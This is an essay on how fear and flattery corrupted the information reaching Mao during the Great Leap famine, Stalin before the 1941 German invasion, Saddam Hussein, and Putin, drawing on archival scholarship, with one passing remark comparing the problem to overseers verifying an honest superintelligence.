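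These numbers may be wrong. The editors of the American Political Science Review, which published the article, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that it may contain errors that make its main findings unreliable. The possible errors are in how the article reported some of its models and in how it compiled or calculated its indicators. Kung and Chen told the journal that the original data are no longer available.

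Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, ran a stricter test by comparing leaders who ranked just above the line between alternate and full membership with leaders just below it. The two groups should have been alike in most other ways, and the gap in grain purchases between them was three times the average gap between all alternates and all full members. This supports the argument about careers, but it comes from one of the same two researchers, and China had only about two dozen provinces, so few of their leaders can have ranked close to the line. Both studies also measured how much grain leaders took rather than what they reported, and an ambitious secretary could take too much grain from his province without lying about its harvest.

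Meng and colleagues calculated that after the state had taken its share of the bad harvest of 1959, the villages still had an average of about 2,329 calories per person per day, nearly three times what they needed to avoid mass deaths. So the famine must have depended on which villages had the grain. The researchers studied 19 provinces that held 77% of China's people. Because officials had falsified the harvest figures, the researchers used each province's weather, soil, land area and rural population to estimate what it should have grown, based on how these factors related to the harvest in years outside the Great Leap.

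In normal years, a province's grain output per person had no clear relation to its death rate. During the famine, more productive provinces had higher death rates, by about half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of output per person. Meng and colleagues checked this in 511 counties by counting how many people born in each year were still alive at the 1990 census, a figure that nobody in the 1950s could have faked. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had lost more of the children born around the famine.

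Meng and colleagues' explanation is the fixed quota in the example above. They estimated each province's target from its past harvests and found that deaths rose with the gap between the target and the harvest. By their rough calculation, rigid quotas account for 32–43% of the famine deaths. Measures of a province's political zeal, such as how many people it had purged in 1957, explained very little by comparison, although they see Kung and Chen's explanation as complementing their own.

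A rigid quota can starve a village even if nobody lies, because a quota based on an accurate record of a good harvest can be too high after a bad one. False reports were only part of the cause of the famine, but they probably helped raise the quotas. The state took more grain each year before the famine, as it would have if local officials kept raising their figures. Meng and colleagues point out that the same thing would have happened if Beijing was learning how much each region could grow.

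They also suggest that the government had a reason to keep quotas rigid, because local leaders knew the harvest better than Beijing did and might misreport it in either direction. Under a fixed quota, a commune can't keep more grain by pretending its crop has failed, but the state also takes the same amount from a commune whose crop really has failed.

### The Lushan conference

In July 1959 the Party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province. In *No Dissent*, Li Rui (1999), then a vice minister and one of Mao's secretaries, recalls that the meeting began cheerfully and that he expected the Party to correct its most radical policies. Mao had already made some corrections that spring, such as ordering officials to return property they had taken from the peasants.

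The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter dated 14 July. He praised the achievements of 1958 and apologised for being a simple man, but he wrote that the leaders had overestimated the grain harvest, which had left everybody believing that the food problem was solved. He said that a habit of exaggeration had spread through the regions and ministries, and that newspapers had printed unbelievable miracles. He wrote that the steel campaign had brought losses and gains, naming the losses first, and he blamed "petty-bourgeois fanaticism". The letter was accurate and polite, but Mao had it copied and handed round to the other leaders.

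Mao replied in a speech on 23 July. He repeatedly told his colleagues to listen to unpleasant words, and said he did not agree that nobody could contradict the Chairman. He also took the main responsibility for the steel campaign, which he called a great catastrophe. But he said his own way of listening was to "listen for one or two weeks and then counter-attack". He remarked that some comrades had deliberately put the word "gain" after the word "loss", and said they were not rightists but were only thirty kilometres away from being so. He also said that the state would collapse within a week if the newspapers printed nothing but bad news, and that if the army would not follow him, he would go to the countryside and raise another one.

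Mao got angry with Peng for telling the truth, whereas Machiavelli had advised princes to get angry with people who held it back. In August the Central Committee condemned Peng as the head of an "anti-party group", along with Huang Kecheng, the chief of the general staff, Zhang Wentian, a vice foreign minister, and Zhou Xiaozhou, the party secretary of Hunan. Peng lost his ministry and Li Rui lost his post. Li recalled that nobody had dared to defend the critics. He had good reason to judge Mao harshly and was writing forty years later, but Mao's own speech supports much of his account.

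The Party then began a purge of "right opportunists" that reached millions of officials and members. Any official who reported a poor harvest would have sounded like Peng. The government claimed a 1959 harvest of 270 million tonnes, when the real one was about 170 million. In Xinyang, a prefecture of some eight million people in Henan, the leaders reported a harvest roughly double the real one and seized grain to match. They put guards on the roads and held back letters to keep news of the famine from getting out. At least a million people died there.

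### Whether Mao already knew

During the famine and afterwards, the government blamed the weather and corrupt local leaders who had exaggerated their harvests. This account suited the rulers in Beijing because it presented them as victims of false information. It was partly true, since the 1958 figures did deceive them for a time and the government organised no systematic relief until the summer of 1960.

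Several historians think that Mao had enough accurate reports by 1959 and chose to discount them. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) found that in late autumn 1958 Mao strongly condemned officials who made peasants do exhausting work without enough food or rest, and that he knew this had led to epidemics, starvation and deaths. He recognized that officials did this because they feared being called rightists. He demanded that they correct the abuses, but would not accept that this meant giving up the Great Leap. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) concluded from Chinese state archives that the failure of the Great Leap was soon obvious and that people deliberately ignored it.

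The Lushan speech supports this reading. Mao mentioned that in the early months of 1959 the peasants had stopped talking to visiting officials and had given them only sweet potato gruel. He also mentioned that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had investigated Changli and reported that the canteens had no merit at all. Mao complained that the investigators had attacked one point and ignored the rest, and he compared them with an ancient official who slandered a poet. So information from outside the chain of party secretaries did reach him, and he dismissed it by questioning the motives of the people who had gathered it.

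Other evidence against Mao is weaker than it looks. In March 1959 he said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Historians often quote this remark, but he seems to have been using the people as a metaphor for industrial projects, arguing that China should build fewer and finish them. Dikötter thinks Mao most likely saw a report on how officials had tortured a man named Wang Ziyou, but it dates from November 1960, after Mao had begun to change course.

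It can also be argued that Mao knew people were hungry but did not know there was a famine. At Lushan he described shortages of vegetables, hair-grips and soap, and said that the worst had lasted only two or three months. Most of the deaths came later, especially in the first months of 1960. Meng and colleagues accept that the leaders may have sincerely expected production to keep growing. Many of them did not believe Peng, and they argued that if output really had fallen, officials must not have enforced collective farming firmly enough. By that reasoning, even a very bad harvest called for more enforcement and did not count as evidence against collective farming.

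What Mao knew probably changed from year to year. In the autumn of 1958 he believed false harvest figures but soon learned that peasants were dying. By July 1959 he knew that the figures had been false, and a minister had told him so in writing. After Lushan he may have known less than before, because he had punished the people who would have told him. This does little to excuse him, since he had worked out for himself in 1958 that fear of the rightist label made officials sacrifice the peasants, and he then started a harsher campaign with the same label. False reports can explain why the state took too much grain in 1958, but not, by themselves, why it took a larger share in 1959.

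### How the truth got through

The government began to respond in the summer of 1960, after much of the dying was over. It sent workers back from the cities to the fields, cut urban rations, let families cook at home and grow their own sweet potatoes, and sometimes ignored the black market. In October a report on Xinyang reached Mao, and in November the Party issued emergency orders to loosen the communes. Mao now accepted the facts, but he blamed the disaster on bad people seizing power locally and the old landlord class making trouble, not on his own policy.

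In January 1961 Mao called for a year of investigation, and that spring senior leaders went to the villages. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, spent about six weeks in his home province of Hunan. Deng Xiaoping went to counties near Beijing. Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, went to Hebei and in May telephoned Mao to say that the villagers wanted to leave the canteens and cook for themselves. In June the Party made the canteens voluntary, two years after Mao had scoffed at the Academy's investigators for condemning them.

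Visiting a village did not guarantee learning the truth. Mao had gone to Suiping, the county of the Sputnik commune, and talked for more than two hours, but afterwards he quoted the commune's party secretary. The visitors of 1961 stayed longer and talked to ordinary villagers. More importantly, Mao had asked for the investigations, so an official could bring back bad news without seeming to attack him. That year the state shipped large amounts of grain to the countryside, drew down about thirty million tonnes of reserves, and began to import more grain than it exported. These measures finally ended the famine.

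At a conference of seven thousand officials in January 1962, Liu Shaoqi admitted that quite a few of the things in Peng's letter were factually correct, and that it was no offence for a member of the Politburo to write to the Chairman. The official edition of Liu's works leaves this passage out. Schoenhals and Stone (1990) translated it in *More Edited Records* from a pamphlet that Red Guards hostile to Liu printed in 1967, but they consider the pamphlet a better record than the official edition.

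Liu added that the Party had been right to purge Peng anyway, because he had led a secret clique and plotted with foreigners. Mao interrupted to agree. Liu said that other officials who had made the same criticisms had done nothing wrong, since they had no clique. Han Fei's rich man similarly admired his son for a warning but suspected his neighbour for giving the same one. Schoenhals and Stone found little evidence for the charges against Peng. He never got his post back, and he died in 1974 after years of abuse that began with the Red Guards. The Party cleared his name in 1978.

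## Stalin and the warnings of a German attack in 1941

Frightened officials gave Mao false figures. Joseph Stalin's officials feared him at least as much, but in 1941 he received a great deal of accurate information and did not act on it. On 22 June Germany invaded the Soviet Union, breaking the non-aggression pact they had signed in 1939. German planes destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground. German troops encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers near the border and, within a week, entered Minsk, the capital of Soviet Belarus.

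Steury (2006), reviewing the retired CIA officer David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, mentions a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that reached Stalin in 1940 and 1941. These are some of the best known.

| Date | Source | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 1940 | Vasily Tupikov, Soviet military attaché in Berlin | Hitler has ordered preparations for a war that will begin in March | Moscow asked for clearer information |
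| 3 April 1941 | Winston Churchill, through the British ambassador in Moscow | Germany began moving three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland | Stalin suspected a British attempt to draw him into the war |
| 21 May 1941 | Richard Sorge, Soviet spy in Tokyo | War may begin at the end of May | By a later account, Stalin mocked Sorge as a man who ran factories and brothels in Japan |
| 17 June 1941 | Soviet agents in Berlin | Germany is ready to attack | Stalin called it disinformation |
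| 20 June 1941 | A telegram to military intelligence from Sofia, in Bulgaria | Fighting may start on 21 or 22 June | That day Soviet officials drafted a protest about German planes crossing the border |
| 21 June 1941 | Alfred Liskow, a German deserter who swam the river Bug | The attack will come in the morning | Late that night Stalin let the army put its border troops on alert |

The Russian Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a list of archive documents, includes the Sofia telegram and many others from the same weeks.

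Stalin's answer to the Berlin report is the best documented. The report's main source was Harro Schulze-Boysen, an officer in the German Air Ministry who secretly opposed the Nazis. Stalin summoned Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence in the state security service, and his minister, Vsevolod Merkulov, to discuss it. Fitin described the meeting in a memoir he wrote in 1970, translated as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015). Stalin did not offer them a seat. He asked whether Germany was planning to attack, and neither man answered, because three days earlier the official news agency had announced that Germany was keeping to the pact. He then asked what kind of man the source was. Fitin said that he was a well-informed German who shared their politics, and that they had no reason to doubt him. Stalin said "Disinformation!" and told them to go. On the written report he told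 Merkulov, in obscene language, where to send his "source".

Fitin remembered the report as naming 22 June, but the text that Russian archives later published does not give a day. It warns that Germany has finished its preparations and could strike at any time. Fitin may have remembered the warning as more precise than it was, but he did deliver it, though he knew that Stalin could ruin him. Afterwards he began to wonder whether his agent had been mistaken. He and Merkulov telegraphed Berlin to have the report checked, and they were still waiting for an answer when the invasion began.

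### Why Stalin did not believe the warnings

Stalin has a reputation for trusting nobody except Hitler, and Fitzpatrick (2018), in *Just like that*, a review of Stephen Kotkin's biography, describes Kotkin's Stalin as suspicious of almost everyone but not suspicious enough of Hitler. Stalin could doubt that Germany would attack without thinking Hitler honest, as long as he thought him sensible. Germany was still fighting Britain, and Stalin could not see why Hitler would make the mistake of starting a second war before finishing the first. Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, describes him as relying on this deduction instead of on what his agents found.

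Stalin's deduction that Germany would not attack before defeating Britain was reasonable but wrong. On 18 December 1940 Hitler had signed a directive to crush the Soviet Union even before the war with Britain was over. Mikhail Meltyukhov's *Stalin's Lost Chance* shows that Soviet intelligence heard about a secret order within eleven days but never learned exactly what was in it. When Moscow asked for more, the reply of 4 January said that the Germans expected to bring Britain to its knees in the spring and would then be free to turn east. The warning was mostly true, but it included a false condition that matched what Stalin already believed. By June Britain had not surrendered, so anyone who relied on the January report could conclude that Germany was not ready to attack.

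Stalin also thought that Britain wanted to draw him into the war, and he had some grounds for this. A Soviet war with Germany would help Britain. Churchill had begun warning him about Hitler in 1940, before Britain had any evidence of a planned invasion, according to War History Online's *A Terrible Mistake*. By April 1941 Churchill had evidence from German messages that British codebreakers had read. To hide the codebreaking, he told Stalin that the information came from "a trusted agent", as quoted by Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. Stalin could not check an agent he knew nothing about, and he had little reason to take Churchill's word.

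In May Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland on his own to propose peace. Anderson (2000), reviewing the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion*, notes that the British then tried to increase Soviet fears of a deal between Britain and Germany. So Britain really was trying to manipulate Stalin while also telling him the truth about the German army. Stalin was still suspicious in October 1942, when Britain was his ally. He wrote to his ambassador in London that Churchill seemed to want the Soviet Union defeated so that he could come to terms with Germany.

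The Germans also worked hard to mislead Stalin. Barton Whaley's *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), named after the German code name for the invasion, attributed the surprise to a campaign of deception. Murphy's *What Stalin Knew* reprints two letters in which Hitler assures Stalin that he is moving troops east to protect them from British bombers and to hide his preparations for invading Britain. He gives his word "on my honor as a head of state" that he will not attack. HistoryNet's review of the book dates the second letter to 14 May 1941. The letters may be forgeries, though Steury finds them hard to dismiss.

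A second Weapons and Warfare article describes another false story, that Hitler would make demands before he attacked. The lie was clever because it explained the troops on the border. A government that wants to frighten its neighbour into giving up land or grain needs a large army in plain view, just as an invader does. Every accurate report of another German division therefore fitted the lie as well as the truth, and Stalin could tell himself that he would have time to negotiate.

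Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow, opposed the war and warned the Soviets himself, in a manner that Steury calls "nothing short of bizarre". Anderson writes that Schulenburg's efforts to prevent the war misled Moscow and fitted in with the official German lies.

The warnings also disagreed about when the attack would come. Tupikov first reported that it would come in March, and then that it would come in the spring. Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups* reprints two messages sent two days apart in May. In one, Sorge expected war at the end of that month, and in the other, an agent called Costa expected an attack on Ukraine in early July. Some of these errors were not the agents' fault. Hitler had ordered the army to be ready by 15 May and later postponed the attack, so a spy who correctly reported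 the first plan would have seemed unreliable by June. Meltyukhov thinks that Sorge, who got his information from the German embassy in Tokyo, also unknowingly passed on German disinformation.

### What the purges did to Soviet intelligence

Stalin had damaged the services that might have sorted these reports. In 1938 and 1939 the state security service recalled almost all its chiefs abroad and shot or jailed many of them. To replace them and others, the Party picked about 800 educated members and trained them for six months. One of them, Fitin, started work in foreign intelligence in October 1938 and was running it by the following May. He admitted that many of the new officers knew foreign languages poorly and had never worked abroad. Haslam points out that the Soviets had no contact with their agents in London throughout 1940, when Stalin most needed to know what the British were doing.

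The survivors of the purges also learned what happened to people who spoke bluntly. Ivan Proskurov, an air force officer who ran military intelligence in 1939–40, insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin replaced him, and he was shot in October 1941. Proskurov's successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's opinions, and he later became a marshal.

Golikov could mislead Stalin without inventing anything. His report of 20 March 1941 described several ways Germany might attack, one of them close to the real plan. But it concluded that Hitler would most likely attack only after beating Britain or making peace with it, and that talk of a war that spring was probably British or even German disinformation. A hurried reader would remember the conclusion. Golikov resembles the yes-man in Prendergast's model, except that he included the evidence and slanted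 only his interpretation of it. He may have believed his conclusion, since it was a common opinion in Moscow and the report also contained rumours of talks between Britain and Germany that seemed to support it.

Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, did much the same on 2 June. He gave Stalin a detailed and accurate description of German troop positions, then added that if Germany did want a war with the Soviet Union, it would probably come after a deal with Britain.

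### The historians' disagreement

Murphy blames Stalin and argues that Soviet intelligence served him well. Steury agrees that the responsibility for ignoring it was "his and his alone". Gorodetsky thinks that the reports were far from clear at the time and tended to confirm Stalin's quite rational assumptions. He holds Stalin responsible for the terror that distorted the reports, but doubts that Stalin had a safe alternative, even with hindsight. Whaley is sometimes grouped with Gorodetsky, but he put more weight on German lies than on genuine confusion.

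The count of 87 warnings makes the evidence look clearer than it was. Steury criticises Murphy for treating nearly everything as a warning, including German troop movements in July 1940 and Hitler's trip in May 1941 to see two battleships. Meltyukhov adds that the editors who published Soviet intelligence reports tended to choose those that later events had confirmed, so the less accurate ones are still unknown. Most historians reject his argument that Stalin was planning to attack Germany, but his point about the selection of documents doesn't depend on it.

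Haslam's main objection to Gorodetsky is that a rational ruler would not have killed his best spies while Hitler was preparing for war. He describes a small circle of men who knew little about the outside world, and subordinates who were afraid to question the basic assumptions of a man who might have them shot. If he is right, Stalin was partly responsible for the ambiguity of the intelligence he received. Golikov and Beria, who both had reason to be afraid, made their reports ambiguous by attaching comforting conclusions to alarming facts.

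Whether it was reasonable to expect no attack also depends on the month. *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941* (Czak, 2014) examined the reports of three Soviet services and found a "muddled, conflicting" picture that was easy to dismiss until it became clear at about the beginning of June. In March or April a sensible ruler might well have expected no attack that summer. This is much harder to say of the third week of June. By then Stalin's defence minister, Semyon Timoshenko, and his chief of staff, Georgy Zhukov, wanted to mobilise fully, and Stalin stopped them.

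Stalin let German planes photograph his defences and German patrols cross the border because he was afraid of giving Hitler an excuse to attack. Czak thinks that by June it was probably too late to prepare without Germany noticing. But being noticed mattered only if Germany had not yet decided on war, so Stalin's caution, like his disbelief in the warnings, rested on the belief that it was still undecided. Nobody can be sure how firmly he believed this, because he did not tell people what he really thought.

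### How distrust cancels a true report

Steury describes how Stalin, once convinced of a plot to deceive him about Germany, took the smallest ambiguity or hint of an ulterior motive as proof that the plot was even larger.

Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbour will attack this month. If an attack is coming, his spies have a 90% chance of reporting it. If he thinks they would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time when no attack is coming, a warning should raise his estimate to 50%. If he thinks his enemies are so keen to plant false alarms that he would hear one 80% of the time when no attack is coming, the same warning should raise it only to 11%. Further warnings will not raise it further if he thinks they are all part of the same deception campaign.

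In the second case the ruler's spies are as good as in the first, and they report the same thing. He learns almost nothing from them because he misjudges how often they are wrong. An honest report does not help a ruler who expects to be deceived, unless he can check it himself or has some other reason to trust the person reporting. Fitin could offer only his word, and Stalin had spent years having men in Fitin's position killed as traitors. The overseers of a superintelligence could face the same difficulty if it were honest but they could not confirm this.

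Holloway's *Stalin and Intelligence* compares Stalin's treatment of the 1941 warnings with his later treatment of intelligence about the American atomic bomb. Stalin was again wary of his spies' reports, and according to a summary of the chapter, this time he was right. A ruler who distrusts his spies will sometimes be right, which gives him no reason to stop distrusting them.

Hitler had the opposite problem in the same campaign, because his intelligence services badly underestimated the Red Army. Meltyukhov writes that they mostly gave him material that agreed with his view of the Soviet Union as a giant with feet of clay. In 1942 Hitler told the Finnish commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that German troops had destroyed more than 34,000 Soviet tanks. He said he would have called anyone crazy who told him beforehand that a country could start a war with 35,000, but that he would have invaded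 anyway.

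## Two wars begun on bad advice: Saddam Hussein and Vladimir Putin

Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq since 1979, invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A coalition led by the United States drove his army out early the next year, and in 2003 the Americans invaded Iraq and overthrew him. When American troops entered Baghdad that April, they seized his government's records, including recordings of his private meetings. Historians therefore got these records almost at once, whereas they waited about half a century for most of the Soviet papers on 1941. Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, ordered the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and his records are still closed. Many people blame flatterers for both men's mistakes. There is a good deal of evidence to test this claim for Saddam, but much less for Putin.

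*A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) contains extracts from 87 of the roughly 2,300 tapes that feature Saddam prominently. Very few tapes date from 2002 or 2003. According to his secretary, Saddam suspected that United Nations weapons inspectors had bugged his palaces and began meeting his advisers outdoors. The tapes are therefore much better evidence about Kuwait than about the war that ended his rule.

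### The decision to take Kuwait

In the summer of 1990 Iraq was deep in debt after eight years of war with Iran, and it accused Kuwait of stealing its oil and pushing down oil prices. In mid-July Saddam met senior members of his Ba'ath Party to discuss a letter of complaint to the Arab League. A man named Muhammad wanted to seize the oil wells first and talk afterwards, because other Arab countries might otherwise send armies to block it. Taha Ma'ruf, a vice president, objected that the world would regard Iraq as the aggressor if it acted before explaining itself. Izzat Ibrahim al-Duri, Saddam's deputy, liked the letter because it would excuse whatever Iraq did next. He predicted that the Arab masses would ask Iraq to act.

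Ma'ruf did contradict a colleague whose plan seemed to amuse Saddam, but they argued about whether the letter or the attack should come first. In the published extract, nobody asks whether the United States would fight.

The fullest study of Saddam's government is the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), for which an American military team used captured documents and dozens of interviews with senior Iraqis. It concluded that Saddam consulted only his son-in-law before deciding to invade Kuwait. The July tape suggests that this is true only of the final order, if at all, since a roomful of colleagues had discussed seizing the wells a little over two weeks before the invasion.

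On 7 August, five days after the invasion, Saddam asked the Revolutionary Command Council, officially Iraq's highest decision-making body, what to do with Kuwait. He went round the table and told the first man to "answer me in just one word". The man said "union", while others preferred self-rule. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, wanted to wait a year or so before full unity. A member named Sa'id correctly expected the United Nations to try to liberate the Kuwaitis but recommended unity anyway. Saddam said he wanted the provisional government in Kuwait to send a letter so that full union could take place the next day. Somebody answered, "At your order, Sir." Iraq announced the annexation on 8 August.

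On 7 August Saddam and his colleagues also discussed how the Americans might react to the invasion. One colleague said, "Even if they engage in a fight with us, so what?" Saddam answered that all the Americans could do was send aeroplanes and drop bombs.

Aides could sometimes change Saddam's mind about methods. When he wanted to search foreign embassies in Kuwait, a colleague warned that a gunfight with the guards would give other countries an excuse to interfere, and suggested cutting off the electricity and telephones instead. Saddam agreed to keep a raid as a last resort.

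Questioning the war itself was more dangerous. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, had no part in the decision to invade. He later said he wrote two reports warning Saddam that war with America was now inevitable and that Iraq would lose. At a meeting on 18 September he began to explain the gap in technology, but Saddam angrily cut the meeting short. This is Khazraji's own account, given after he fled Iraq. But Saddam did dismiss him before the American attack, which began four months after that meeting. If Khazraji told the truth, Saddam had an accurate forecast from his most senior soldier and rejected it, as Stalin had rejected his spies' warnings.

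Saddam had also kept his spies from giving him such forecasts. That autumn he told his advisers that he had forbidden the intelligence services to draw conclusions about America from newspapers and political analysis, because "that is my specialty". Their job was to find hard facts, so nobody had the duty to tell him that he had misunderstood the United States.

### A ruler who asked for the truth

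Saddam knew that his subordinates might mislead him. In July 1984, during the war with Iran, he told a group of air force officers that people he ordered to investigate something would want to find something simply because he had asked. He said the truth satisfied him, "even the painful one". He complained that his own General Command used to keep things from him until noon, so he went to the front after battles and questioned ordinary soldiers, sitting with them and their commanders.

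This is good practice, and better than many democratic leaders manage, but it did not solve the problem. In another wartime conversation, an officer assured him that a modified tank of 1950s design was now in the same class as an improved American M60. Woods and colleagues call this gross misinformation and add that Saddam doesn't seem to have known the difference. In the spring of 1991, after the defeat in Kuwait, his son-in-law Hussein Kamil told him that the inner circle had been too scared to report how low the soldiers' morale was. By 2003 Saddam no longer visited his units.

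Saddam also made it easy to guess which answer he wanted. On 1 May 1991 he asked an officer to describe how the Republican Guard, his best troops, had fought the Americans, and mentioned that he had his own explanation for President Bush's ceasefire. When the officer said that the Americans had met resistance, Saddam supplied the words "there was a fighting spirit", and the officer repeated them and said the enemy had then pulled back its tanks. Unlike Prendergast's worker, who has to guess his supervisor's opinion, the officer could hear Saddam's. Yet he also gave Saddam some of the facts, including that American helicopters had attacked from beyond the range of Iraq's guns and that one division had suffered badly.

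### The minister of health

The most famous story about Saddam's court is set in 1982, at a low point in the war with Iran. According to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis, Saddam asked his ministers for candid suggestions, and the minister of health proposed that he step down temporarily and return once there was peace. Saddam had him taken away at once, and the next day the minister's wife received his body in pieces. The story comes from a single interrogation report of June 2004, in which the head of Iraq's weapons industry, a relative of the minister, told it 22 years after the event.

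*Tyrants Kill Their Victims Twice*, an article by another relative in the Arab online magazine Raseef22, differs on nearly every detail. The minister, Riyadh Ibrahim, had already left office when security men raided his house at four in the morning on 25 August 1982. They shot him soon afterwards and gave his body to the family on condition that it be buried immediately. Saddam said on film that Ibrahim had ignored a memo about a medicine that was killing wounded soldiers. His sister-in-law says the family still doesn't know the real reason he was killed. She recalls that he once called himself and his colleagues "sheep, not ministers", and that he had angered Saddam in a cabinet session by asking why the Ministry of Information had a bigger budget than the Ministry of Health.

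The son of Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, Saddam's predecessor as president, thinks Ibrahim died because he stayed close to al-Bakr and criticised the government in his company. The son rules out a version of the popular story in which Ibrahim proposed bringing al-Bakr back. The Americans heard a slightly different version, so his denial doesn't refute theirs.

Saddam certainly had Ibrahim killed, and nobody has produced evidence that Ibrahim was guilty of anything. The scene in the cabinet room is doubtful, and the claim that his body was dismembered is more doubtful still, since his family would have reason to remember it. The killing could still have frightened other ministers into silence, because none could be sure what Ibrahim had done wrong and so what they should avoid.

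Other people criticised Saddam and survived. The diplomat Nizar Hamdun told Middle East Quarterly that Saddam circulated a letter Hamdun had written for discussion among the leadership, and sent him a signed 75-page reply that accused him, among other things, of giving a copy to the CIA. Saddam did not punish him, and Hamdun suggested that Saddam may have sensed his loyalty. In October 1994 Saddam's son Qusay told the Republican Guard's commanders that his father meant to invade Kuwait again. Their chief agreed at once, but some division commanders gently warned that their troops couldn't yet fight the Americans. Saddam replied that they were counting losses while he saw a spiritual battle. He considered jailing the main objector but only told him to read less. Large numbers of American troops then arrived in Kuwait, and Iraq called off the attack.

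### What Saddam did not know in 2003

By then the army had fewer people who would speak up, partly because Saddam had appointed people for loyalty over competence. He put relatives in command of important units, and in one region he made a naval officer the military adviser for a land war. In December 1995 General Raad Hamdani told a conference that Iraq should give up its heavy divisions and prepare for guerrilla war, because the Americans could see and destroy anything it built. Saddam was furious and called him a mental hostage of American thinking. Two days later the air force was due to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of spare parts and training, but it reported instead that it would be stronger.

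In December 2002, three months before the American invasion, some Republican Guard commanders decided to tell Saddam how bad things were. His secretary, Abid Hamid Mahmud, stopped them before the meeting and said, "You must make him happy," and they went in and lied. Mahmud later told the Americans that Saddam didn't know how weak the army was because he relied on untrustworthy written reports, but other officials blamed Mahmud.

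The best of these stories all depend on Hamdani, who is also the hero of several of them. He is the source for the conference, the secretary's instruction, Saddam's advice about reading, and Qusay's refusal to pass on objections to the plan for defending Baghdad. A general has an obvious motive to claim, after a defeat, that he saw it coming. But a second interrogation report supports what he said about the 1994 meeting, and many other officers described the same habit of lying in accounts that didn't make them look brave. One air defence general said that officers from first lieutenant upwards lied to each other until the lie reached Saddam.

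Inventors flattered him too. Saddam ordered the agency in charge of weapons production to give a young hacker whatever he needed to infect American satellites with a virus. The agency's head said badly paid university professors exaggerated their results because Saddam rewarded promising projects with money and cars. In 2001 the security directorate warned him that Pokémon, a cartoon popular with Iraqi children, was a Zionist plot and that its name meant "I am Jewish" in Hebrew. The directorate could safely report this because Saddam already believed in Zionist plots.

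The evidence is against a popular theory that scientists also tricked Saddam into thinking he had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which would explain why he behaved as though he were hiding them. The Iraq Survey Group's *ISG Final Report*, often called the Duelfer report after the American official who led the search in 2004, concluded that Iraq's ability to make such weapons was essentially destroyed in 1991. Saddam hoped to rebuild it after sanctions ended, mainly because he feared Iran. He knew that Iraq had no such weapons, but his generals did not. Tariq Aziz later said that the army's morale fell when Saddam told senior officers, shortly before the invasion, that they would have to fight without them.

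Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains the secrecy differently. If Iraq admitted more about its old programmes, it would prove that it had lied, but if it kept denying them, the sanctions would stay. The leadership also had trouble controlling its own officials, who didn't reliably cooperate with the inspectors as war approached in 2002 and 2003, even though the regime needed them to. Saddam had earlier ordered Iraqis to resist and intimidate inspectors, so officials might well have thought obstruction was safer. Distortion therefore affected the leadership's orders as well as the reports it received.

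Saddam's worst error in 2003 was to think that the Americans would never march to Baghdad. He drew this conclusion himself from real events, not from a false report. The Americans had left Vietnam after losing 58,000 men, while Iraq had lost 51,000 in a single battle on the Fao peninsula. They had also stopped short of overthrowing him in 1991 and had left Somalia after 19 deaths. Saddam worried more about a coup and about Iran than about the United States. After a career like his, a fear of coups was sensible, and he was well informed about the dangers he had built his security services to look for. Kevin Woods, who led the American study, said in remarks published by the Washington Institute that the captured documents show a genius at managing Iraq's internal affairs.

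Saddam may even have had access to an accurate warning. In March 2002 his intelligence services prepared a report on "Next Stop Iraq", an article in which the American analyst Kenneth Pollack argued for an invasion, but it is unknown whether the report reached him. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis doubts that accurate information would have saved him. It also thinks his rage at Hamdani was partly an act, because he had privately ordered studies of other countries' wars against the Americans.

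False reports did direct damage during the invasion. Commanders at the front reported one victory after another, and the information minister, whom foreign reporters nicknamed Baghdad Bob, repeated much of this on television. Saddam decided that the main attack would come from Jordan and began to redirect his forces just as the Americans were about to break through south of Baghdad. One Ba'ath militia commander did not know that American tanks had entered the city until he encountered one.

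### Putin goes round the room

On 21 February 2022 Putin questioned his Security Council much as Saddam had questioned his colleagues about Kuwait. The council includes the heads of the army, the spy agencies and the government. Putin asked whether Russia should recognise the independence of Donetsk and Luhansk, two parts of eastern Ukraine where Russian-backed separatists held territory. He sat at a desk at one end of a large Kremlin hall, with the members a long way off, and one by one they walked to a lectern and gave their opinions. Putin said he had not discussed the matter with them beforehand because he wanted to hear their unprepared views.

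Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, suggested giving Western governments one last chance to make Ukraine carry out an earlier peace agreement. When Putin pressed him, Naryshkin said he would support recognizing the two regions' independence. Putin asked whether he would support it or did support it. Naryshkin then said that he supported making the regions part of Russia. Putin told him that they weren't discussing that, and Naryshkin said he supported independence.

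The broadcast shows a spy chief trying to guess the answer Putin wanted and going too far, so it is poor evidence of what he or anyone else really thought. State television showed the meeting as if live, but some of the watches in the pictures suggested that it had taken place hours earlier. If so, the Kremlin had time to cut Naryshkin's embarrassment and chose to leave it in. The council did not debate a full invasion, which began three days later. The Financial Times reported a year afterwards that even the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, learned of the invasion only a few hours in advance, which would have left him little chance to warn against it.

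Putin had also spent two years avoiding Covid-19. Visitors had to quarantine or take Russian tests, and when the French president, Emmanuel Macron, refused a Russian test that month, Putin seated him at the far end of a very long table. William Burns, the director of the CIA, told Congress in March 2022 that Putin's circle of advisers had narrowed and that questioning his judgement had never helped an adviser's career.

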